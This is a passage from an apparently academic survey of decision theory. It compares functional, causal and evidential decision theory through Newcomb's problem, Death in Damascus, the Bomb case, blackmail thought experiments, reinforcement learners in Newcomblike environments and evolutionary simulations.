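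Suppose the agent sees that box B is full and takes "exactly one of them is true" as a mathematical fact she has learned. If she supposes she takes both boxes, she must suppose the digit is zero, and if she supposes she takes only B, she must suppose it is not. Box B is full in both cases, so she takes both boxes. But agents who reason this way find the million only 10% of the time, while agents who would take only B find it 90% of the time.

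As a provisional fix, Yudkowsky treated the full box as a physical event that depends on both computations. Setting the agent's output then changes what is in the box but not the digit of pi. He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc.

### The twins' game with unreliable hardware

In the robots' version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a fault reverses the program's output with probability *e*, independently in each robot. The Oslo owner receives $1,000,000 if the Lima robot cooperates, plus $1,000 if his own robot defects. The two suppositions about the output are worth:

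- do(OUTPUT = cooperate): (1 − *e*) × $1,000,000 + *e* × $1,000
- do(OUTPUT = defect): *e* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *e*) × $1,000

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2*e*) × $999,000.

| Chance of a fault (*e*) | Output "cooperate" | Output "defect" | Advantage of "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| 1% | $990,010 | $10,990 | $979,020 |
| 10% | $900,100 | $100,900 | $799,200 |
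| 49% | $510,490 | $490,510 | $19,980 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |

FDT therefore recommends cooperating for every *e* below one half. Above one half, faults reverse the output more often than not, so the output "defect" is better. CDT's answer doesn't change with *e*, because a 1 in the Oslo register earns the Oslo owner $1,000 more than a 0, whatever the Lima robot's arm is likely to do.

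The two robots can have different fault rates. If the Lima robot's is *f* and the Oslo robot's is *e*, cooperating is better when (1 − 2*f*) × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − 2*e*) × $1,000. With a flawless Oslo robot, this holds as long as *f* is below 49.95%. The faults can also be correlated. The million depends only on the Lima arm and the thousand only on the Oslo arm, so if a single solar storm could reverse both registers, the expected values would be the same as with independent faults at the same rates.

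Yudkowsky's alternative graph suggests a different kind of fault, in which the Lima robot runs the same program with probability *q* and otherwise runs something unrelated. Cooperating is then the better choice when *q* exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as for an opponent who may or may not be a twin. The two kinds of fault are equivalent here, because a register that reverses its bit with probability *f* behaves like one that follows the program with probability 1 − 2*f* and otherwise tosses a fair coin. A fault rate of 49.95% therefore corresponds to a *q* of 0.001.

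FDT recommends cooperating even with this much noise because the million is a thousand times larger than the bonus for defecting. If the bonus were $400,000 and the Oslo robot worked perfectly, cooperating would be better only if the Lima robot's fault rate were below 30%.

### Ratifiability and the slip of the hand

Philosophers distinguished decisions from movements well before anyone proposed FDT. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, added a test called ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). The agent imagines that she has made a final decision, then compares all the acts she might perform given that decision. The decision is ratifiable if the act she decided on is still the best.

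The comparison requires cases in which the agent decides on one act and performs another. She must give these cases some probability, because EDT values an act by conditioning on it, and she can't condition on an event she gives zero probability. Jeffrey therefore limited the test to agents who think they might fail to carry out their decision, for example because a hand slips.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor foresees decisions with 99% accuracy but knows nothing about slips.

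| Final decision | Value if her hand takes B alone | Value if her hand takes both |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who has decided to take only box B would do better if her hand slipped and she took both, so that decision is not ratifiable, whereas the decision to take both is. Jeffrey's test therefore lets EDT recommend taking two boxes.

An FDT agent can accept every number in this table, but she still compares $990,000 with $11,000, the two entries in which decision and movement agree. Ratifiability compares entries within a single row, and a late bit flip would make that comparison relevant.

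The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. If her 99% accuracy applied to the final movement of the hand, including any slips, then in either row taking B alone would be worth $990,000 and taking both would be worth $11,000. Only the decision to take B alone would then be ratifiable.

### Learners that depart from their policy on purpose

Engineers build slips into some machines deliberately. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from the rewards its actions bring, has to try actions it currently rates as inferior, or it may never discover that one of them is better. An "ε-greedy" learner usually takes its top-rated action, but takes another with a small probability ε. A "softmax" learner takes every action with some probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours those with higher ratings. Designers usually reduce ε or the temperature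 as learning goes on.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners in environments that respond to both their actions and their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they act. They treat the policy as Jeffrey's "decision" and the action drawn from it as the "act".

The opening example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, without other drivers knowing which. On careful days its journeys take longer, but the drop in accidents makes up for this, so the experiment favours careful driving. However, once many such cars are on the road and known to be careful, other drivers cut them off. The journeys become much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully today while the car's reputation stayed fixed.

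Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small payoffs and a predictor who knows the learner's policy but not the outcome of each random draw. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, taking one box pays 10*p* on average and taking both pays 10*p* + 5. In the learner's records, taking both boxes therefore averages 5 more, whatever *p* is. Yet the learner's overall average is 5 + 5*p*, which is 10 if it always takes one box and 5 if it always takes both.

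Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. They prove three main results about learners of this type:

- **Where a policy can settle.** Suppose a learner takes its top-rated action ever more reliably, and its ratings become accurate if its policy settles. Any policy it settles on is then strongly ratifiable in the situations it keeps encountering. In their Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes.
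- **Existence.** If rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists.
- **Failure to settle.** In some environments the learner almost certainly never settles. Their "Repellor Problem" has three actions and one strongly ratifiable policy, an even mixture, but a softmax learner that comes close to the mixture tends to move away from it.

The ratings become accurate under several standard learning rules if the learner keeps exploring and suitably shrinks its updates. If exploration stops, the learner only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Always taking one box meets that condition, since it involves a single action. Endless exploration therefore prevents the learner from settling on one-boxing.

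A learner that keeps exploring may never settle on one action, yet still take one box most of the time. An ε-greedy learner that usually takes one box earns about 10. When it tries both boxes it earns about 15, which can push its rating for taking both above 10 and make it switch. The predictor, who knows the new policy, then nearly always leaves the opaque box empty, and the payments drop to about 5. The rating soon falls below 10 and the learner goes back to one box. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the switches to both boxes becoming ever rarer. A learner that starts with a low rating for taking one box will keep taking both. Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies allow either pattern. They rule out a lasting split between the two actions, because constant one-boxing pays 10 and constant two-boxing pays 5.

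A ratifiable policy can be a good one. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has predicted her policy and will wait in the city where he expects her to be. Her reward is 10 if she escapes him and 0 if she meets him. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and also the only strongly ratifiable one. An ε-greedy learner can't settle on this policy, because such a learner always favours one city. Softmax learners were simulated on a variant in which the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo is 5. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learners reliably reached it provided that the temperature fell slowly enough.

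These results depend on the predictor not knowing the random draw. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a stored number, the seed. A predictor who had the learner's code and seed could foresee every exploratory action, so exploring would not depart from the computation. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and the learner's records show a higher payoff for taking one box. An earlier experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), trained a standard learner that explored 10% of the time on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. It reported that learners came to choose the actions with the highest expected utility, which is what one should expect if the forecast tracks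 the action.

The same holds for twins. If the Oslo and Lima robots learn with the same seed and the same inputs, they explore at the same moments, and their records show that cooperating pays $1,000,000 and defecting pays $1,000. If their seeds differ, then when one robot explores, the other usually does not, and each robot's records show that defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating.

A designer can also have the learner assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues note that such learners usually end up with the policy that EDT ranks highest, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which studies another design, takes the view that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

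### A mismatch the agent can see

In all these cases the agent chooses without knowing whether an error has happened. Suppose instead that the robots' program returns "cooperate", and the Oslo robot then checks its register and finds that a fault has changed the value to "defect". It can restore the value or leave it. Each register independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, and both robots run the same checking routine.

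If the robot takes its own fault as given, leaving the error earns its owner an extra $1,000. The expected cost is about $1, from the one-in-a-million chance that the Lima robot has also had a fault and also leaves the error. FDT nevertheless recommends restoring the value and giving up the $1,000. As with transparent boxes, it uses the observation only to pick out which output to set, then evaluates that output as if the fault had not yet happened. Evaluated that way, a routine that restores the value yields $1,000,000 for certain, while one that leaves the error yields about $1 less on average.

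MacAskill's Bomb case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has the same structure with much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a note saying that the predictor foresaw Right and so put a bomb in Left. Taking Left means burning slowly to death. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

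CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100. FDT, on MacAskill's reading, recommends Left, because if the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and she could take an empty box for free. An agent whose output is Left burns to death once in a trillion trillion cases, while one whose output is Right loses $100 almost every time. Left is therefore better in advance unless she would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death.

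MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. He expects the reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), adds a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes a person only if he foresees, with 99.9% accuracy, that thirty years after waking she will cut off her own leg for no benefit. FDT tells her to cut it off, although by then she is certainly awake.

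### What the simulation saw

Whether FDT recommends Left depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill's story leaves out. A commenter on his essay considers the case in which the simulation saw no bomb in Left. The simulation would then have taken Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb there must be facing one of the predictor's rare errors. Her output on seeing a bomb had no influence on the forecast, so FDT, like CDT, recommends Right.

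If the simulation did see the bomb, the conflict returns. The real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, but as in Newcomb's problem, this doubt gives a selfish agent no reason to take Left. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point, and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), the essay that proposed pragmatic FDT, reaches a related conclusion by considering the note. If the predictor simulated the agent without any note, she must have written the note before she knew whether there would be a bomb, so it carries no information. For the note to be informative, she must have modelled how the agent would respond to it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) therefore rewrites the case so that the boxes are transparent and the prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing the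 bomb. This seems the right way to state the objection, because defenders of FDT can't avoid it by disputing the details of the case.

### Replies that accept the bomb

Demski accepts that the agent should take Left. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, he argues that one should judge a choice by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem. By the story's figures, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. He compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a good bet after losing it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT against the case, by appealing to the subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor.

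MacAskill doubts that prior probabilities are the right standard, because someone who expected to prefer avocado but learned by tasting that she prefers hummus should choose the hummus sandwich. Demski replies that his standard gives the same answer, because it ranks policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado" in advance. This answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with a lost bet has a weakness, because the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live, while a gambler who has lost cannot take the bet back.

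*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the agent to a company that faces ransomware. An extortionist encrypts the company's data only if it predicts that the company will pay, because a refusal loses it money and draws police attention. A company that always refuses almost never suffers an attack, but once in a trillion trillion times the extortionist misjudges it, and the company loses its data. The essay treats the policy as good despite that loss. It describes the wider dispute as one in which critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy.

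The analogy makes taking Left easier to understand, but some of its appeal comes from features that Bomb lacks. Real companies that refuse to pay may discourage future extortionists, but MacAskill's agent will never face another one. The essay also had to add the extortionist's costs to give the predictor a reason to spare those who refuse.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives up the claim that taking Left is the rational choice. It asks readers to commit now to acting as they would have bound themselves to act, a rule much like that of Meacham's committal decision theory. Someone who has committed and then sees the bomb takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, even though she may regard the act as irrational. This yields FDT's recommendations without requiring her to suppose that the box is empty when she can see the bomb. The proposal gives someone who never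 made the commitment, or who now wishes to break it, no reason to take Left.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests, more simply, that an agent in this position has probably been misinformed about the predictor. If three calculators disagree, at least one is faulty. Likewise, an agent disposed to take Left who finds a bomb there should suspect that the predictor is not as described. This possibility can change what FDT recommends. Suppose there is a chance *u* that the predictor plants a bomb and writes the note for everyone. The output "Left" then costs about *u* × *D* on average, where *D* is the amount the agent would pay to avoid the death, while "Right" costs $100. If *D* is $10 million, FDT recommends Right once *u* exceeds one in 100,000.

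MacAskill's story rules out such doubts by stipulation, so the calculation doesn't remove his objection. But it shows that FDT would advise almost any real person who found such a note to pay the $100. Readers horrified by Left may be responding partly to their own doubts about the predictor.

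## Whether either supposition is a sound guide to choice

An agent who takes Left in the Bomb case acts on a supposition that contradicts what she can see. Many causal decision theorists think this is enough to discredit FDT. But a CDT agent also evaluates her options by supposing things she knows to be false, and FDT's defenders argue that these false suppositions do more harm.

### Death in Damascus

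A CDT agent who faces a perfect predictor has to imagine that the predictor makes a single mistake, on the choice she is now considering. The two sides disagree about whether this does any harm in Newcomb's problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares turn to Death in Damascus, a problem based on a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. In the story, a man flees Damascus to escape Death and finds Death waiting for him in Aleppo. Bell and colleagues later gave their learners a version of the problem.

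In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the world is deterministic, and Death filled in his appointment book using perfect forecasts of human behaviour. An agent in Damascus hears that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo for $1,000. She survives if she and Death are in different cities, and she values survival at $1,000,000.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
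|---|---|---|
| She stays | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She flees | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

An FDT agent supposes that Death's entry changes along with her output. Staying then brings $0 and fleeing brings −$1,000, so she stays home and dies there.

A CDT agent has more trouble. Let *s* be her confidence that she will stay. She knows that Death's book matches her behaviour, so *s* is also the chance she gives to Death going to Damascus. She holds this chance fixed when she compares her options:

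- Stay: (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000
- Flee: *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so CDT recommends fleeing. But once she expects to flee, she also expects Death to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better, so she has a reason to abandon any firm plan she makes.

Joyce proposed in 2012 that she should not act on her first calculation, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes his procedure. The agent regards herself as someone who chooses the better option, so a result in favour of fleeing is evidence that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will flee, recalculates, and repeats this until her confidence stops changing. That happens when the two options are worth the same:

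(1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 = *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

*s* = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 50.05%

She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and each option seems to her worth $499,500. She also knows that she will certainly die.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce permits either option, or tossing a coin of any bias to decide. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT only determines what she should believe at this point, not how she should act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that she tosses a mental coin whose bias matches her confidence. She then flees to Aleppo 49.95% of the time and dies there with $1,000 less.

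### The coin she will not buy

The agent's mental coin is a pseudorandom computation. She can't foresee its result, but Death can by running the same computation. Ahmed, who devised the bet on determinism, used this in the 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", where someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Even Death can't foresee how that coin will land, so if she lets it choose her city, she has a 50% chance of survival.

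With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1, or $499,499. A CDT agent who has finished Joyce's procedure values each city at $499,500, so she declines the coin to save a dollar. If she stops deliberating earlier, she values one city at more than $499,500 and still declines the coin.

Her valuation treats her pseudorandom choice as if it were as unpredictable to Death as the coin. When she imagines staying or fleeing, she holds Death's location fixed and so leaves his knowledge of her computation out of the calculation. But she still believes he has that knowledge. If asked to bet on her own survival, she would give herself no chance without the coin and an even chance with it. By her own estimate, then, declining the coin saves her a dollar and gives up about half a million in expected value.

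This is more troubling than the CDT agent's behaviour in Newcomb's problem, where she can say that the predictor has already decided whether to make her rich. Here nobody rewards irrationality, and she knows she could have an even chance of escaping.

### What causal decision theorists can reply

Joyce's version of CDT permits the agent to stay in Damascus, so it doesn't require her to waste $1,000. This helps with the original story but not with the coin, which his version still ranks below both cities.

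A causal decision theorist can do better by separating the purchase from the journey. Suppose the agent must first buy or decline the coin, and will choose a city later if she declines. Her later choice is then a future event she can predict, rather than the act she is evaluating, and she knows that Death has predicted it too. Let *b* be her confidence that she will buy. For simplicity, assume that travel is free and that, if Death foresaw the purchase, he picked a city independently of where she would go without the coin.

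- **Decline.** If Death foresaw this, he also foresaw her city, and she dies. If he foresaw a purchase, she has an even chance. Declining is worth *b* × $500,000.
- **Buy.** She has an even chance whatever Death foresaw, so buying is worth $499,999.

Buying is better unless she is more than 99.9998% sure that she will buy. An agent who deliberates as Joyce recommends will therefore end up almost certain to buy the coin.

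This reply works only if she really makes two decisions. If she must choose at once among staying, fleeing and following the coin, the original calculation applies again. It is awkward for CDT that half a million dollars' worth of survival depends on whether she decides in one step or two.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, but offers another case that no standard version can handle. In Death on Olympus, the agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. She values immortality at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she talks with the gods, which she values at $1,501.

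| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She goes to Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing leaves the agent worse off than going to either city, so CDT rules it out. A CDT agent therefore goes to one of the cities and dies with nothing, while an FDT agent climbs and dies with $500. EDT also recommends climbing. The only known exception among causal theories, according to the paper, is Spohn's, which takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

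A committed causal decision theorist can still say that the climber makes a mistake, because Death was already on his way to Olympus and she would have lived if she had gone anywhere else. Anyone who accepts the same defence in Newcomb's problem can accept it here. But it is harder to believe in this case, because nobody pursued by a perfect forecaster has ever obtained the extra value that the climber forgoes.

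### False suppositions that give good advice

The objection to CDT can't be that every impossible supposition leads to bad advice, because Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

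An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying would be proof that her house is sound. CDT and FDT agents refuse. The CDT agent imagines paying while the termites and the letter stay as they are, which would mean that the predictor had sent the letter in error. The FDT agent imagines that if she paid, she would probably have received the letter on a different occasion. If *t* is the chance of termites, a policy of paying costs an extra (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average and saves no houses.

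So the CDT agent's impossible hypothetical does no harm in this case. It omits the link between her choice and the letter, but the letter carries no money. In Death in Damascus, the link she omits determines whether she lives. CDT's suppositions cause trouble when they leave out a dependence that affects the payoff. The question is whether such a dependence should count if it isn't causal.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

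FDT takes such dependences into account, but it has the agent suppose that a fixed function returns an output it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions, which are called counterpossibles.

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if FDT's suppositions worked like those in proofs by contradiction, everything would follow from them. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, for example, mathematicians suppose that some finite list contains them all, multiply the list together, add 1, and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the false supposition. If FDT did the same, and an agent's function in fact returns "B alone", then had it returned "both", box B would have been empty, but it would also have been full and contained a round square.

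Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may be impossible. Number theorists discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be provable. An FDT agent also only has to work out how predictions of her choice would change if her algorithm had a different output. They conclude that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical.

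The comparison with twin primes is convincing for an agent who is still deliberating. Like the inspector with her two calculators, she is uncertain about an output she hasn't computed. The comparison is less convincing for an agent who already knows what she will do, because once a conjecture has been proved, number theorists ask what would follow if it were false only to find a flaw in the proof.

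Pearl's surgery avoids the explosion in either case. The agent sets the output node and recalculates only along the arrows, so she never derives everything that follows logically from "my function returns *both*". But the answer then depends entirely on which arrows the graph contains. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT ideally needs an operator that takes any logical sentence and describes the situation in which it is true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that someone supplies the graph.

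A case from the philosopher Andy Egan shows how much FDT's recommendation depends on the graph. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she very much wants to live. *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that FDT allows several models of this case. If being a psychopath consists in being disposed to make such choices, an arrow runs from her output to her being a psychopath, and she refrains. If psychopathy is instead a condition that influences her acts, as the lesion does, there is no such arrow. The paper prefers the first model, on reasonable grounds about what psychopathy is, but the FDT formula doesn't determine which model to use.

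Schwarz also argues that an agent who supposes that her function returns a different output would have revised degrees of confidence that break the laws of probability. She should stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic, or she could no longer calculate anything. But the axioms entail that the function does not return that output, so she would be certain of the axioms and of something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem about expected utility also covers FDT. That theorem requires the revised degrees of confidence to obey the laws of probability. A defender can give up their claim without giving up FDT, but the theory then loses one of its formal supports.

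### Whether a possible malfunction is a better supposition

CDT seems to have an advantage here because a bit flip like the one in Oslo could really happen, and we can say what would follow without a new theory of conditionals.

This advantage shrinks against a forecaster like Death. If the world is deterministic and Death has studied its past state, he would have foreseen that a cosmic ray would strike the agent's brain and send her to Aleppo, and he would be waiting there. For her to reach Aleppo while Death goes to Damascus, something must happen that he could not have foreseen, such as Lewis's late miracle, which breaks the laws of nature. So the CDT agent is supposing something physically impossible.

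Physical impossibility is still easier to handle than logical impossibility. Physicists often describe worlds with slightly different laws without contradicting themselves, but nobody can consistently describe a world in which 6288 + 1048 is 3159. CDT's supposition is therefore better defined than FDT's in every case, even when it contradicts what the agent knows about the predictor.

But a well-defined supposition can still be the wrong one to use. An agent deciding whether to flee does not expect a ray or a miracle, and she is not asking what would happen if one struck. If we suppose that her reasoning ends in "stay" while her body goes to Aleppo, we are supposing something that happens to her rather than something she decides.

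### The parity argument

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument against critics who say that an FDT agent is deluded in thinking she controls what her decision function returns, because the function has only one possible output on her input. They reply that a deterministic CDT agent is in the same position. The laws and the past allow her only one act, yet under CDT she imagines several and chooses between them. Any principled objection to controlling one's "decision type", they say, also applies to controlling one's "decision token".

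The argument succeeds against a critic who relies only on the fact that the output is already fixed. If that were enough to rule out control, nobody in a deterministic world would control anything.

A causal decision theorist can offer a better criterion, which is what would change if an engineer interfered with the robot's run of the program. The value in the robot's register would change, because the run causes it. But no interference with this run would change what the program correctly returns, or what the robot in Lima does. By this test, the robot controls its own act but not the program's output, even if determinism is true.

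A defender of FDT can accept the test but question its relevance. The engineer tests what follows from interfering with a run at some point, whereas the robot is considering the different ways a run could end without interference. In such runs, the Oslo robot never returns 1 while the Lima robot returns 0 on the same input. Each side has identified a real difference, and the parity argument doesn't settle which one should matter to someone making a choice. The argument removes an objection to FDT but doesn't make the theory's suppositions any clearer.

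### Twins made of software

The most vivid case for control without causation involves an agent and a twin that are certain to act alike. A deterministic AI program is trying to get money only for itself. Its makers copy it exactly and run the two copies in identical simulated rooms, so far apart that no signal can pass between them before both have acted. Each copy can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Each room has a whiteboard.

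Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard will appear on the other's. If someone offered it $10,000,000 to make the two boards differ, any trick it tried would fail, because the other copy would try the same one. According to this argument, for practical purposes, a copy can put words on the distant board by writing them on its own, and can get $1,000,000 by sending $1,000,000.

A CDT program that is 99% sure its copy will take the $1,000 values taking the money at $11,000 and sending it at $10,000. But it can work out in advance that a program that sends the money will receive $1,000,000, so it should never expect $10,000.

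The same reasoning extends to the past. Suppose the makers stored a third copy on Monday and ran it the next week on the inputs that the others received on Friday. It would do whatever the others did. So a copy choosing on Friday settles, in one sense, what the Monday copy would do on those inputs. The choice determines which answer was always correct, but it doesn't change the stored file, just as choosing in a deterministic world doesn't change the future.

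Several objections to this use of "control" deserve an answer:

- **Control normally runs one way.** A driver controls the car, and the car doesn't control the driver. Here each copy controls the other to exactly the same extent. This suggests that neither moves the other, and that both are results of the program they share.
- **Interference breaks the link.** If an engineer wipes one whiteboard, the other keeps its writing, so the copies fail the same test as the robots. The argument's supporters grant this and say that an agent needs to know what would accompany her choice, whether or not she causes it.
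- **The argument may support EDT instead.** The complaint about the $10,000 is that the program uses a value it should not expect after acting. An EDT agent always uses the value she should expect after acting, so the complaint favours her theory at least as much as FDT. To favour FDT, the argument needs a further reason to ignore other correlations, such as the one between smoking and the lesion.
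- **Real cases are less exact.** Small copying errors, differently coloured walls or random noise might separate the copies. If the correlation stays strong, the payoffs still favour cooperating, but the claim that the boards must agree is gone and only a high probability remains.

The objection about EDT seems the most serious. Exact software twins show that CDT can recommend an act by comparing outcomes that the agent knows can't occur. But she needn't therefore suppose a different output for her function, because conditioning on her act gives the same advice in that case.

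### Fair problems

FDT's defenders judge which supposition is right mainly by results, holding that the better theory is the one that makes its followers better off. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether causal decision theorists would hide decision theory textbooks from their own daughter, for fear that learning the "correct" theory would make her poorer.

No theory wins in every situation, because someone could reward only people who follow EDT, or only people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor responds to which boxes the agent takes, not to the theory behind the choice. They say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a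 rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet formally define what makes a problem fair. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts in the same way as a stored copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead compare the FDT agent with a CDT agent who is punished for acting in the same way as a copy of herself. But they have no general method for translating a problem about one agent into an equivalent problem about another. Without one, people may call a problem unfair because FDT does badly in it.

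Schwarz's Procreation case tests the restriction. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he strongly prefers a miserable life to not existing. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having one. A CDT agent in his place has no child and is happier.

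Whether FDT does worse in this case depends on what we change when we compare the two theories. If the father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows, the son does better with CDT, just as the lone CDT program did better among TDT programs in the earlier game. If father and son always follow the same theory, FDT does better, because a CDT father has no child. This second comparison, in which both players change together, is the one that seems natural for twins. But nothing in the definition of fairness requires us to change the father's theory, and the real son can't change it.

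### How to measure success

Schwarz also objects that "doing better" has more than one meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares's case of mechanical blackmail illustrates this. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09% of people who would refuse.

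| Policy | Average result before any blackmail | Result for someone already facing the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | −$900 | −$1,000,000 |

FDT uses the first column and recommends refusing, even to someone who has already received the threat. It recommends paying instead if the error rate is above 0.1%. CDT and EDT use the second column and recommend paying.

Schwarz thinks that refusing is insane in such a case, especially if the victim can escape ruin for $1 and will never face such a threat again. He admits that this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also grants that the first column answers a sensible question, namely which decision rule an engineer should install in a robot that she wants to do well over its lifetime.

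The engineer's question is different from the robot's, however. Someone can profit from a false belief if a billionaire offers a reward for holding it, but the belief is still false. Causal decision theorists similarly argue that someone can benefit from being disposed to refuse blackmail, even if refusing is a mistake when the threat arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares put utility first and think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were not the one that produces the best outcomes. Their position has force, but both sides accept that the agent should get what she wants. They disagree about whether doing well means doing better than people with other policies or better than she would have done by choosing the other available option.

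Schwarz would build a successful robot another way, as a CDT agent that cares about others. In the twins' game, an agent who values a dollar for her twin at just over a tenth of a cent for herself cooperates under CDT, because cooperating costs her $1,000 and gives the twin $1,000,000. A victim who would enjoy taking the blackmailer down with him can refuse under CDT. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

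### Topper's evolutionary model

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, examined the claim about results by having the theories compete in simulated populations of agents that play games with one another. In each generation, the program adds up each agent's payoffs over 100 rounds. It then copies 1% of the agents, removes 1%, and assigns a random type to 0.1%, with higher scorers more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed.

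The main experiment is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. Of the 10,000 agents, a third always cooperate, a third always defect, as a CDT agent would, and a third follow FDT. Before each game, an agent receives a signal about its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time.

An FDT agent cooperates only if the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT agent. It supposes that any FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and over time FDT agents take over. The result is sensitive to the conditions:

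- **Signal strength.** If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect, so they do exactly as well as CDT agents. They start to dominate at about 65%.
- **Starting numbers.** If CDT agents start out as the large majority, FDT agents rarely meet one another and also defect. They take over only if random mutation raises their share to about half. Without mutation, the ratio stays at about nine to one.
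- **Payoffs.** FDT agents did well in all six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, functional decision theory (FDT) agents took over within 100 generations when the predictor was right 99% of the time. With random payoffs and accuracies, they took over quickly in three of six runs.

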